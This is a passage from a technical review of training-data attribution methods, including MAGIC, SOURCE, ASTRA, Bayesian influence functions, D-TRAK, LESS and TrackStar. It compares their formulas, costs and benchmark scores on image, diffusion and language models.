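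On CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, while the other methods' predictions weren't of the right order of magnitude. That error can't explain their low scores, because the LDS only uses ranks.

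The existing methods were TRAK and EK-FAC, both computed at the final weights. Ilyas and Engstrom don't state how many models either method averaged over, which matters a lot for TRAK. TRAK would therefore not necessarily score 0.25 with one model or with a hundred.

MAGIC's LDS was noticeably lower when a larger share of the data, 20%, was removed, while the other methods' scores stayed below 0.4.

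### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC computes an influence function without the usual approximations. The list $w$ again has one number per training example, but the numbers can now also take values between 0 and 1, which scale the example's loss during training. With $F(w)$ for the resulting model's output, MAGIC predicts

$$\hat F(w)=F(\mathbf 1)+\nabla F(\mathbf 1)\cdot(w-\mathbf 1),$$

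where $\mathbf 1$ is the full dataset. Ordinary influence functions use the same straight-line prediction, but they get the gradient $\nabla F$ from a formula that assumes training has reached a minimum. MAGIC gets it by applying the chain rule to every training step, starting from the last.

1. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final weights. Call it $\Delta_T$.
2. For the last training step, work out how each example in the batch changed the weights, and take the dot product with $\Delta_T$. This is the example's contribution through that step.
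3. Carry the gradient back through the step to get $\Delta_{T-1}$, which measures how the final test loss depends on the weights before the step.
4. Repeat until the first step, and add up each example's contributions.

With plain SGD, carrying the gradient back through step $t$ means multiplying it by $I-\eta_tH_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. TracIn leaves out these factors. With Adam, the calculation also goes through the running averages, so the formula matches the optimiser.

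The toy model from the TracIn section shows the procedure. It trains on A and then on B, and the test example is a copy of A. The final weights are (0.09, −0.01), so the test gradient is (−0.91, 0). The step on B changed the weights by (−0.01, −0.01), and the dot product of this change with the test gradient is 0.0091. Carrying the gradient back through that step gives (−0.819, 0.091). The step on A changed the weights by (0.1, 0), and the dot product of this change with the carried-back gradient is −0.0819. The estimated effect of removing either example is its dot product with the sign reversed.

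| Removed | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.0819 | +0.0860 |
| B | −0.0091 | −0.0091 |
| A and B | +0.0728 | +0.0860 |

The predictions for single examples are close. The prediction for the pair is worse because B does harm only by undoing part of what the model learned from A. If A is gone, B has no effect, but the straight-line prediction still subtracts the harm B did when A was present. Larger removals involve more of these interactions, so MAGIC's accuracy falls.

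The backward pass needs the model's weights at every step, in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much space. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues published in 2025. REPLAY keeps only a few states at a time and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training. The number of states it keeps grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. This method works only if a rerun reaches exactly the same weights as the original run.

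Training also has to be smooth, and Adam can make it less so. Adam divides by the square root of its running average $v$, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero. At $v=10^{-12}$ the slope is 500,000. For Gemma, Ilyas and Engstrom added $10^{-6}$ to $v$ inside the square root, which limits the slope to at most 500. Their image network uses a smooth approximation of the maximum instead of the exact maximum that such networks often use.

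The results of 0.96 and 0.97 are for training routines chosen to suit the method. Someone who has already trained a model in a way that isn't smooth can't count on this accuracy, even if they have the code, seed and data order.

### Why TRAK does poorly on a single run

One reason is that TRAK is designed to predict the effect averaged over seeds, not the effect on a single run. Suppose that removing a subset changes the output by a shared amount, which is the same under every seed, plus a run-specific amount, which averages to zero over seeds. If the two are uncorrelated and the run-specific part has $r$ times the variance of the shared part, even a perfect prediction of the shared part has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+r}$ with the outputs of a single run. A correlation of 0.25 would correspond to $r=15$. Ilyas and Engstrom didn't measure $r$, so it is unclear how much of the gap on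 CIFAR-10 comes from this difference in target.

Run-specific effects probably don't fully explain why the existing methods performed at chance on Gemma. The Gemma runs all start from the same pretrained weights, and Vary and colleagues found that the seed matters much less for fine-tuned text models than for image networks trained from scratch. If run-specific effects are also smaller in fine-tuning, a method that is accurate for the average model should have done fairly well on Gemma.

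TRAK also uses no information about the training run except the final weights. If the toy model trains on B first and then on A, B's gradient is zero when the model trains on it, so removing B changes nothing. But at the final weights, (0.1, 0), the dot product of B's gradient with the test gradient is −0.09, so a method that uses only those weights would classify B as an opponent of the test example.

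Scores from one set of weights are also noisy. Averaging over a larger ensemble reduces the noise, but it also removes the run-specific part. If the ensemble's scores carry no information about what is specific to a single run, their correlation with that run can't exceed $1/\sqrt{1+r}$, however large the ensemble is.

The fair comparison for MAGIC's 0.96 is the 0.25 from the same test, not the 0.271 that Park and colleagues reported for TRAK on CIFAR-10. They removed half of the data and averaged over seeds. Removing half is a much harder test of a straight-line prediction than removing 1%. But a 1% test without a fixed seed would be nearly hopeless for any method, because differences between seeds would be much larger than the effect of the data.

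### Many predictions for fewer backward passes

MAGIC scores every training example in one backward pass, but it needs a separate pass for each test example. Each pass takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one A100 graphics processor. Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for one test example. For 1,000 test examples, MAGIC would take about 250 hours, but TRAK would need little more computation than for one, because nearly all its gradients are for the 50,000 training images.

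*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining test examples. The backward pass starts from a test gradient, and differentiation is linear, so starting from a weighted sum of test gradients gives the same weighted sum of the influence scores. With 500 test examples and time for 50 backward passes, each pass produces one list of combined scores, and the method estimates each test example's scores as the closest combination of the 50 lists. Finding that combination requires an additional pass forwards through training for each list, so the total computation falls by somewhat less than a factor of ten.

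But this makes the estimates less specific to each test example. In the extreme case of a single pass, the scores for every test example are a multiple of the same list, so the ranking of the training examples is either the same or reversed from one test example to another.

Accuracy depends on which sums you measure. A method called MAGE chooses sums that keep the total squared error in the scores small, but some predictions have much larger scores than others. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 test images, the lengths of the score vectors spanned 8.6 orders of magnitude, and a quarter of the images accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. MAGE therefore reproduces those images' scores almost exactly and gives little weight to many of the others. A second method, SPELL, rescales the test examples so that each counts about equally, as it does in the LDS.

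The table gives the LDS for 500 test examples, with the seed fixed and 300 retrained models at each removal size. The language model is similar to GPT-2 and has 92 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on simple children's stories from the TinyStories collection.

| Data and share removed | MAGE, 50 passes | SPELL, 50 passes | MAGE, 100 passes | SPELL, 100 passes | Exact, 500 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
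| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.236 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.454 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.170 | 0.270 | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.778 |
| TinyStories, 1% | 0.298 | 0.393 | 0.434 | 0.545 | 0.995 |
| TinyStories, 5% | 0.297 | 0.395 | 0.435 | 0.549 | 0.996 |

The last column tests MAGIC again on a different image network, averaged over several seeds. MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower than in the original paper and fell further when 5% of the data was missing. The LDS showed no such drop for fine-tuning on the stories, which lasted only 256 steps at a very low learning rate. This probably kept the model close to where a linear approximation is accurate.

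SPELL saves computation but loses much of the exact method's accuracy. With a fifth of the passes, it kept about half of the exact method's LDS on CIFAR-10, and with a tenth it kept 37%. Chen and colleagues compared SPELL with other ways of choosing the sums, such as choosing them at random, which scored 0.246 on CIFAR-10 with 50 passes and 1% of the training data removed. They didn't compare it with TRAK. Existing methods reached 0.25 in the original CIFAR-10 test, so it isn't clear that a heavily compressed MAGIC would do much better.

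An investigator who cares about 50 particular predictions should use the 50 passes on those. For a larger set, the choice between MAGE and SPELL depends on which predictions matter. With 500 passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MAGE scored 0.92 on the quarter of images with the largest influence and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest, while SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59. Ranking the images by the length of their test gradients gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the length of their score lists (the rank correlation is 0.999), so an investigator can see how uneven the influence is before running any backward pass.

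### SOURCE

SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates the calculation over the whole training run using a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments, typically three, and assumes the average gradients and curvature are constant within each one. The long product of factors then reduces to one simple expression per segment.

Take a single direction in the weights with curvature $\sigma$, and a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. If an example pushes steadily in that direction throughout the segment, the total effect at the end of the segment is proportional to

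$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and a later segment of the same kind multiplies that effect by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. The table shows the results for $\eta K=100$, for example 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature | Effect in SOURCE | Effect with an undamped inverse | Share left after one more segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Almost 0% |
| 0.01 | 63 | 100 | 37% |
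| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 10,000 | 99% |

In steep directions, SOURCE agrees with influence functions within a segment, and later training erases the effect of early examples. In flat directions, influence functions assume the weights will eventually move very far, but a real run stops long before that. SOURCE accounts for this, so it doesn't require a converged model. Its formula is close to damping with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, so the training run supplies a value for the damping.

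SOURCE uses the checkpoints of one run, but its derivation averages over the order of the batches, so it can't capture effects that depend on exactly when that run used an example.

### A more accurate inverse

Both influence functions and SOURCE multiply a gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix. EK-FAC computes this product quickly by assuming, among other things, that different layers don't interact. It makes further assumptions for the convolutional layers that image networks use. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, ask how much accuracy these assumptions lose. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it step by step:

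$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x_k-v\big].$$

Here $v$ is the test gradient, $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation of it, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The bracket measures the remaining error, which is zero when $x_k$ is the exact answer. EK-FAC's inverse turns that error into a correction.

The older iterative method leaves out $P$ and often needs thousands of steps. Stopping it after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the intended damping was 0.014 and the best step size for the older method was 0.01, so stopping after 200 steps would add 0.5, about 36 times the intended amount. The extra damping mostly suppresses flat directions, and leaving those out clearly lowered the LDS in experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. ASTRA usually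 converged in fewer than 200 steps, but it has to run them for every test example, in addition to the computation that EK-FAC requires.

The tests covered two small regression datasets, three image collections and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. They used 100 random halves of the data, with 10 to 100 models retrained on each half. Using a single model, influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and ensembles often reached about 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on a small part of CIFAR-10, where an ensemble with ASTRA reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

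When scores came from one model, the ASTRA versions of influence functions and SOURCE also did better than TRAK and TracIn in most settings. Wang and colleagues gave TracIn the same checkpoints as SOURCE, so TracIn's lower score isn't due to covering less of the training run. They tried eight projection dimensions for TRAK on CIFAR-10 and kept the best one. They didn't compare against TRAK on GPT-2.

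Ensembles helped ASTRA more than they helped EK-FAC. On FashionMNIST, the advantage of an accurate inverse became much clearer after averaging. This would be expected if EK-FAC's error is mostly bias, which averaging does not remove.

In these results, the scores came from one model, but the targets were averages over many seeds. An LDS of 0.5 therefore means that one network's gradients predict average behaviour fairly well. It doesn't show how well ASTRA or SOURCE would predict a rerun of that network with the same seed.

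### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. Instead of a single set of weights, they consider a probability distribution over weights, in which sets with a lower training loss are more likely. If example $i$'s loss $\ell_i$ counts with weight $\beta_i$, the probability of weights $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(\theta))$. Differentiating the average of an output $\phi$ over this distribution gives

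$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\phi]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\big(\mathbb E[\ell_i\phi]-\mathbb E[\ell_i]\,\mathbb E[\phi]\big)=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi).$$

The influence of a training example is therefore minus the covariance between its loss and the output. To estimate this covariance, one starts from the trained weights, takes many small training steps with added random noise, and records the losses along the way. If the losses on a training picture and a test picture tend to rise and fall together, the training picture is a proponent. A penalty keeps the weights near their trained values, so the result describes one particular checkpoint.

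For ordinary models with a single well-defined minimum, the leading term of this covariance is the usual influence function. Unlike the usual formula, the covariance is still defined when the Hessian has no inverse.

In tests with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method performed about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small training sets and slightly worse on large ones. Both consistently beat plain gradient dot products and TRAK. All the scores came from one checkpoint, so the comparison is evidence only against single-model TRAK. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble might have improved TRAK's results.

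The size of the advantage is hard to interpret for three other reasons. The LDS values varied substantially between five repetitions of the whole experiment. The original network trained for eight epochs, but the retrained ones trained for only one. The paper's version of the LDS ranks the test images within each subset, whereas Park and colleagues' version ranks the subsets for each test image. A method could therefore do well on the paper's version by identifying which images are hard in general.

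The results for text were worse. On Pythia-14M, a very small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, the Bayesian method scored 0.110, even after a wide search for good settings. EK-FAC scored 0.221, and the gradient dot product, which is TracInCP with only the last checkpoint, scored 0.198. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling weights well in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap, but they have not yet shown this. The Bayesian method's clearest advantage is speed on larger models when there are few test examples. On the largest Pythia models they tried, with 400 training texts and 18 test texts, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC.

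### TRAK on diffusion models

All of TRAK's results so far are for models that classify, match or predict text. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image, and the network estimates that noise as $\hat\epsilon$. The loss is the squared error $\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2$, averaged over different amounts of noise.

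Zheng and colleagues found by accident that TRAK works better here with other model output functions than with this loss, the obvious choice. Their method, D-TRAK, uses TRAK's formula with the gradient of $\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2$, the squared size of the network's estimate. This function doesn't depend on the true noise, so it doesn't measure whether that estimate is right.

Zheng and colleagues computed scores using only the model being explained, with no ensemble. The next table gives the LDS for predicting the training loss on held-out images and on images the model generated. Each target was the average loss of three models retrained on the same subset. CIFAR-2 here contains two CIFAR-10 classes, and ArtBench-2 and ArtBench-5 contain paintings in two and five styles. For the paintings, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, with LoRA.

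| Data | Test images | TracInCP | TRAK | D-TRAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-2 | Held out | 0.055 | 0.236 | 0.337 |
| CIFAR-2 | Generated | 0.037 | 0.159 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10 | Held out | 0.010 | 0.136 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated | 0.014 | 0.103 | 0.161 |
| ArtBench-2 | Held out | 0.178 | 0.273 | 0.324 |
| ArtBench-2 | Generated | 0.139 | 0.200 | 0.265 |
| ArtBench-5 | Held out | 0.109 | 0.210 | 0.275 |
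| ArtBench-5 | Generated | 0.090 | 0.195 | 0.239 |

Even with one model, TRAK beat TracInCP in every comparison, and D-TRAK beat both. These scores used gradients at 100 noise levels per image. D-TRAK with 10 noise levels still beat TRAK with 100.

It is puzzling that the gradient of the loss is a poor choice for predicting the loss. Zheng and colleagues offer no full explanation, but comparing the two gradients gives a clue:

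$$\nabla\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2=2(\hat\epsilon-\epsilon)^\top\nabla\hat\epsilon,\qquad \nabla\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2=2\,\hat\epsilon^\top\nabla\hat\epsilon.$$

The gradients of the loss and of D-TRAK's function both contain $\nabla\hat\epsilon$, which describes how the network's estimate of the noise depends on its weights. The loss gradient multiplies this by twice the remaining error, while D-TRAK's gradient multiplies it by twice the estimate. If the true noise in one pixel is 1.00 and the estimate is 0.98, these factors are −0.04 and 1.96. Once the network fits well, the remaining errors are small and erratic, so the loss gradient may lose much of the information about how the network treats the image. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that D-TRAK's function retains more of the information in $\nabla\hat\epsilon$.

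Several of their other experiments fit this explanation. When they mixed the two gradients in different proportions, the mixture that corresponds to the ordinary loss did worst. At one end of the range, the multiplier was only the random noise, without the network's estimate, and even that did better. Using the plain average of the estimated noise also worked, with an LDS of 0.292 on held-out CIFAR-2 images, compared with 0.195 for the loss in the same experiment. D-TRAK did best at the final checkpoint, while TRAK did better at earlier ones, when the remaining errors would be larger.

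But this explanation is incomplete, because the largest single value in the estimate also leaves out the true noise, and it scored only 0.115. For classifiers, Park and colleagues similarly found that the gradient of the log-odds works better in TRAK than the gradient of the loss, even for predicting the loss. There was a theoretical reason to use the log-odds beforehand, but D-TRAK's function for diffusion models was found by trial and error, so there is little reason to assume that it will be the best choice for a new kind of model.

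D-TRAK also outperformed TRAK in a test that didn't use the LDS. Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores under each method, retrained the model, and generated images again from the same random noise. On CIFAR-2, the new images had a median similarity to the originals of 0.881 after removing D-TRAK's top images and 0.943 after removing TRAK's, where 1 means no change. For the paintings in ArtBench-2, the figures were 0.769 and 0.840. In the LDS tests on CIFAR-2, ArtBench-2 and a collection of celebrity photographs, D-TRAK also beat TRAK ensembles and datamodels.

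## Language models, where retraining is rarely possible

The tests so far used models that researchers could train many times. A developer usually pretrains a large language model once and keeps at most a few checkpoints, so TRAK has no separately trained models to average, and checkpoints from one run share much of their noise. For many open models, including Llama and Qwen, only the final weights are available. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can therefore use methods that follow the training run, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, only on their own fine-tuning runs.

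The LDS has the same problem, since measuring it for pretraining would mean pretraining again on many subsets of the data. Vary and colleagues reduced the number of retrainings, but the language model they tested was GPT-2.

Storage is another obstacle. A model with 8 billion weights has a gradient of 8 billion numbers for every training text. At two bytes a number, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes and a million gradients take 16 petabytes. Projecting each gradient down to 4,096 numbers reduces the total to about 8 gigabytes. Even with projection, computing the gradients takes roughly as much computation as training on all the texts once.

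Two methods from 2024, LESS and TrackStar, combine ideas from TracIn and TRAK in ways that need only one model.

### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to choose fine-tuning data. Given a few examples of a target task, LESS picks the 5% of a large collection of instructions and answers that should help most. Its score for a training example $z$ and a target example $z'$ is

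$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after epoch $i$, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch, and $\Gamma$ is the direction in which Adam would move the weights if its next step used only $z$. This is TracInCP with Adam's update in place of the training gradient and a cosine in place of the dot product.

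Using $\Gamma$ addresses TracIn's mismatch with Adam. In the earlier example of two weights with typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, the first weight now correctly contributes about 100 times as much to the product as the second, instead of 10,000 times.

Cosine similarity corrects for the length of the answers. LESS averages the gradients of an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), and gradients in different directions partly cancel. If each token's gradient had length 1 and their directions were unrelated, the average would have a length of about 0.32 for ten tokens and 0.03 for a thousand. Dot products therefore favour short answers, and Xia and colleagues found that this made the selection markedly worse.

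The checkpoints come from a warm-up run, which trains a LoRA adapter for four epochs on a random 5% of the data. LESS then computes $\Gamma$ for every candidate at each checkpoint and projects it to 8,192 numbers. For about 270,000 candidates, this took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the results filled 17.7 gigabytes of storage. The stored vectors can be reused for any number of target tasks. If a task has several parts, such as the 57 subjects of the exam-question test MMLU, each candidate gets its highest score over the parts.

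The table shows Llama-2-7B's results after fine-tuning on different selections. TydiQA has questions in nine languages, and BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks. The text search is BM25, and the hidden states column shows results for examples that the model represents similarly to the target examples.

| Test | Random 5% | Text search | Hidden states | LESS | All the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
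| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS made the best selection on all three tests, and on TydiQA, training on its 5% beat training on the full dataset. With Mistral-7B, it beat the full dataset on all three. The warm-up run mattered a lot. Averaged over the tests, LESS scored 49.3 with four checkpoints and 47.8 with one, while random selection scored 46.0. Using gradients from the original Llama-2-7B, without warm-up, gave only 46.2, although that version also lacked Adam's running averages.

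LESS has no equivalent of TRAK's inverse matrix, so two identical examples both get full credit. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that their scores don't support counterfactual reasoning about the data.

### TrackStar

TrackStar does use an inverse matrix, and its developers applied it to pretraining. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model of 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They scored every passage, without first narrowing down the candidates by text search. For a passage or query $z$, TrackStar computes

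$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},$$

and the score is the cosine between the passage's $G$ and the query's $G$. Here $V$ holds the optimiser's running average of each weight's squared gradient, $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ is a matrix of summed gradient products like TRAK's $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Both vectors contain $R^{-1/2}$, so their dot product contains the full inverse $R^{-1}$.

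TrackStar divides both gradients by $\sqrt V$, whereas LESS adjusts only the training gradient. In the two-weight example, TrackStar counts both weights equally. The division therefore does more than imitate the optimiser's step. Chang and colleagues interpret it as a rough correction for curvature, made separately for each weight before the projection mixes the weights.

They also changed what goes into $R$. Their queries were statements to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and many shared the same template. With TRAK's choice of matrix, passages that resembled the template kept coming out on top. TrackStar instead uses

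$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}},$$

where $R_{\text{eval}}$ comes from the gradients of the queries. Directions that the queries have in common are large in $R_{\text{eval}}$, so the inverse shrinks them and leaves more of what is specific to each fact. For C4, $\lambda$ was 0.99.

TrackStar also uses the cosine, but for the opposite reason. It adds up token gradients instead of averaging them, so long passages have large gradients, and without the cosine the top results were often long and irrelevant. The stored vectors for C4 took up 87 terabytes. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model was still rising when the projection reached 65,536 dimensions, but a larger one would have needed more memory than was available.

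### Finding text that states a fact

For 5,415 facts, Chang and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked texts state the fact, measured by mean reciprocal rank, and whether training on those texts makes the model more likely to give the right answer. Since they couldn't repeat the pretraining, they trained the finished model for a single step on each of the top ten texts separately and averaged the changes in the answer's probability.

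These tests used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from a collection called T-REx and all of C4. Gecko is a separate model that compares texts by meaning. The dot product and cosine rows use one checkpoint, and for C4 they include the division by $\sqrt V$.

| Method | T-REx: reciprocal rank | T-REx: change in probability | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: change in probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
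| Text search | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | +0.35% | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | +0.65% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Text search and Gecko were much better at finding statements of the fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding texts that affect the model's predictions. Even the sentences that T-REx lists as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%. The same difference appeared in the mT5 experiment, which used actual retraining.

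Many of TrackStar's results support an answer without stating it. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia and guessed from that. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for the statement that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

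TRAK's score of 0.001 is for a single model, so it doesn't show how an ensemble would perform. But the same implementation scored 0.401 when Chang and colleagues ranked only 300 distractors per fact, as Park and colleagues had. A good result on a few hundred candidates is evidently weak evidence of how well a method can search through millions. Chang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to TRAK's output function, which they applied to whole texts instead of token by token, and to the lack of normalisation.

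Text search doesn't always perform best. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, includes a fact-finding task that replaces names in the training texts with related but wrong ones, for instance Microsoft with Google. This removes much of the word overlap that text search depends on. The table shows the share of relevant texts that each method ranked in its top 50.

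| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text search | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Hidden states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

Gradient cosines beat text search on every model, but on the largest one they only tied with hidden states, which need no gradients.

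Benchmarks like these differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a method fails. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* varies one thing at a time. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew the source of each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK put the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents were in its top 50. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the question's format reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. Text search did well throughout, because each function had a unique name.

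The researchers traced much of the problem to averaging over tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and after training the model predicts them confidently. Since the gradient of the usual loss is $1-p$ times that of the log-odds, a crucial token with probability $p=0.99$ keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, while uninformative tokens that the model can't predict keep most of theirs. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Using the log-odds gradient for each token raised this to 35%, and then counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%.

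The log-odds gradient also helped when the researchers repeated the mT5-style experiment of removing top-ranked passages and retraining, with eight retrainings per setting. At the largest number of removals, changing only the gradient increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using the log-odds gradient and counting only the top ten tokens increased the drop from 7% to 23% for the dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, though the choice of tokens mattered much less here, changing the drop by at most six percentage points. For TRAK, switching to the log-odds gradient means removing the factor $1-p_i$ from its formula. On CIFAR-2, removing that factor had lowered the LDS by a fifth, so the best formula for image classifiers isn't necessarily the best for text.

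### Choosing useful training data

LESS clearly beat text search in its own evaluation, but it had no advantage when Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on selections from Tulu 3, a newer collection of instructions.

| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Text search | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Weighted hidden states | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
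| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

The three random selections differed from each other by up to 1.5 points, so most of these gaps may be noise. Still, the results show no sign of the nearly four-point gain on MMLU that Xia and colleagues found. The two studies used different base models and different data, and either could explain the discrepancy. Llama-3-8B was already far better at these tests than Llama-2-7B, so data selection may have had less room to improve it.

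Results were similar for pretraining data. Jiao and colleagues took a 1-billion-weight model at two points in its training and trained it from each for 200 more steps on selected web pages. From the later point, the average score over seven tests was 49.83 with random pages, 50.26 with pages chosen by either gradient cosines or text search, and 50.63 with pages chosen by a simple classifier that selects educational pages. The gradient method needed 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier needed 1.07 times as much.

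One reason for the mixed results may be that gradients reflect a text's form as much as its content. Xia and colleagues had argued that LESS goes beyond surface cues, citing a Bengali question for which it chose an English example of the same kind of task. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) disputes this with evidence that gradient similarity in language models depends on the answer's format, not the task's content, and that LESS tends to select examples in the same format. The Bengali case would fit both accounts if the English example had the same answer format as the question.

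The same weakness appears when filtering out harmful data. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. On a measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect, LESS scored 0.627 with Llama-3.1-8B. When the ordinary data also included safe refusals of harmful requests, which look much like the unsafe examples, its score fell to 0.372. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, scored 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them.

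Gradient scores can still be useful for selecting data during training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions to make it better at summarising conversations. At every step, they dropped the half of the batch whose gradients had the lowest dot products with those of the target task. When they ranked examples separately for each layer, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the target text, was 5.11, compared with 6.31 when training on everything. They didn't compare this with selection by text search or a classifier, so the result doesn't show that the gradients were necessary.

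Data that mattered in the past can also differ from data that would help now, because a model that has learned a fact thoroughly gains little from seeing its source again. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes this point while arguing that attribution should guide the choice of pretraining data. It says that attribution can explain why some data helped, and that developers can turn the explanation into a rule for choosing new data.

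### Predicting the effect of removal

TrackStar's success in the one-step test doesn't mean it can predict the effect of removing a passage from the training data. Quirke and colleagues, who developed the Bergson library, measured the LDS of four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 test texts.

| Method | LDS |
| --- | --- |
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
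| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

They followed Ilyas and Engstrom's set-up, so this tests predictions about one particular run. TrackStar came last, probably in part because it projects its gradients, while EK-FAC used full gradients. Its cosine similarity also discards the size of each example's effect, which is harmless when searching for relevant passages but not when the scores have to add up to a prediction.

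Liu and colleagues tested larger models by continuing the pretraining of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 short sequences each, then replaying the run without each of 50 sequences in turn. On GPT-2, predictions from the AdamW formula of Deng and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the true changes in loss, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833. These are good results, and the formula works with the optimiser that developers use. But with 32 sequences per batch, each run lasted only 16 steps, and errors in such formulas build up over longer training.

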